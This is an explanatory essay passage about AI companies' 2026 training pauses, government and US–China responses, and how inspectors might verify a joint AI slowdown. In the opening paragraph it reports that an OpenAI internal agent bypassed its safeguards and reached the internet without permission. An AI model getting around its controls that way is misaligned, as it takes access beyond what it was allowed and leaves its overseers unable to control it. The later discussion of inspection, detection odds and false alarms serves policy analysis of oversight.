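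In September OpenAI paused again after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that this pause covered training, evaluation, and any use of the company's most capable models with outside tools.

Anthropic delayed training its next model without being prompted by an accident. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the company put off pretraining, the first stage, until at least January 2027. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, was moving more than 100 others, and fixed over 18,000 weaknesses in its own systems. Smaller research projects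 continued, which would make up for part of the delay. Amodei said Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its security by January.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, argues that nobody outside Anthropic could check this pause. Outsiders never saw the original start date, and Anthropic alone decides when its preparations are good enough. It also released new versions of its products that autumn as usual. But the blogger believes the company postponed something, because its October prospectus for investors mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

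The pauses at both companies show that developers can stop important work for weeks without waiting for their rivals to do the same. They are weaker evidence that either company would stop for a year, or when one more training run might win the race. If Anthropic was three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week pause would use up half that lead. The companies also chose what to stop and when to start again, so the pauses don't show that anyone else could make them stop.

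Governments did less to slow development. According to Alberto, President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal and said that "whoever wins AI wins". At the end of September, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*). Auditors might find that a company had ignored its own rules, but a voluntary accord can't force the company to slow down.

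The United States and China also agreed that month to hold talks on superintelligence and set up a channel for discussing AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel would not limit development, but it could help each side tell an accident from an attack, which matters a great deal if either relies on the threat of sabotage.

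### What would inspectors need to find out?

Arms-control treaties have tended to restrict weapons and activities that other countries can observe. According to the New Indian Express, the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground nuclear tests because nobody could detect them reliably from a distance. Amodei's model for a speed limit on AI is SALT, the American-Soviet talks that capped the number of missiles, which satellites could count. But from outside, a data centre training a new model looks the same as one answering users' questions.

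To verify a joint slowdown, inspectors would have to know where the large collections of chips are and what they are being used for. Bostrom suggests a simple version, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors confirm that their biggest AI centres are idle. A waiting period like Amodei's is harder to check, because a company would be allowed to keep running a new model as long as it didn't use that model to improve the next one. Inspectors would need to see who was using the model and for what.

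Embedded evaluators could do some of this by reading a company's records, talking to its engineers and observing training as it happens. But Mowshowitz says Anthropic and OpenAI haven't given evaluators all the employee-like access they promised, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. Rival governments would have even more to hide from each other.

The faster someone could cheat, the better the inspectors must be. Suppose they have a 10% chance each month of discovering a secret project. A project that needs a year would escape detection 28% of the time, while one that needs three months would escape 73% of the time. If better algorithms shorten the work, inspections that were once adequate may no longer be.

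Too many false alarms could also wreck an agreement. If inspectors monitored 100 compliant data centres, and each had a 1% chance of setting off a false alarm in a given month, there would be at least one false alarm in about 63% of months. Bostrom warns that accusations of cheating could themselves lead to conflict, so the parties would need an agreed way to investigate an alarm before responding to it.

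Even perfect inspections of this kind would show only that people had stopped development, not that AI was becoming safer. Before the parties resumed, someone would have to test whether the safeguards had improved enough, and the parties would have to extend the pause if they had not.
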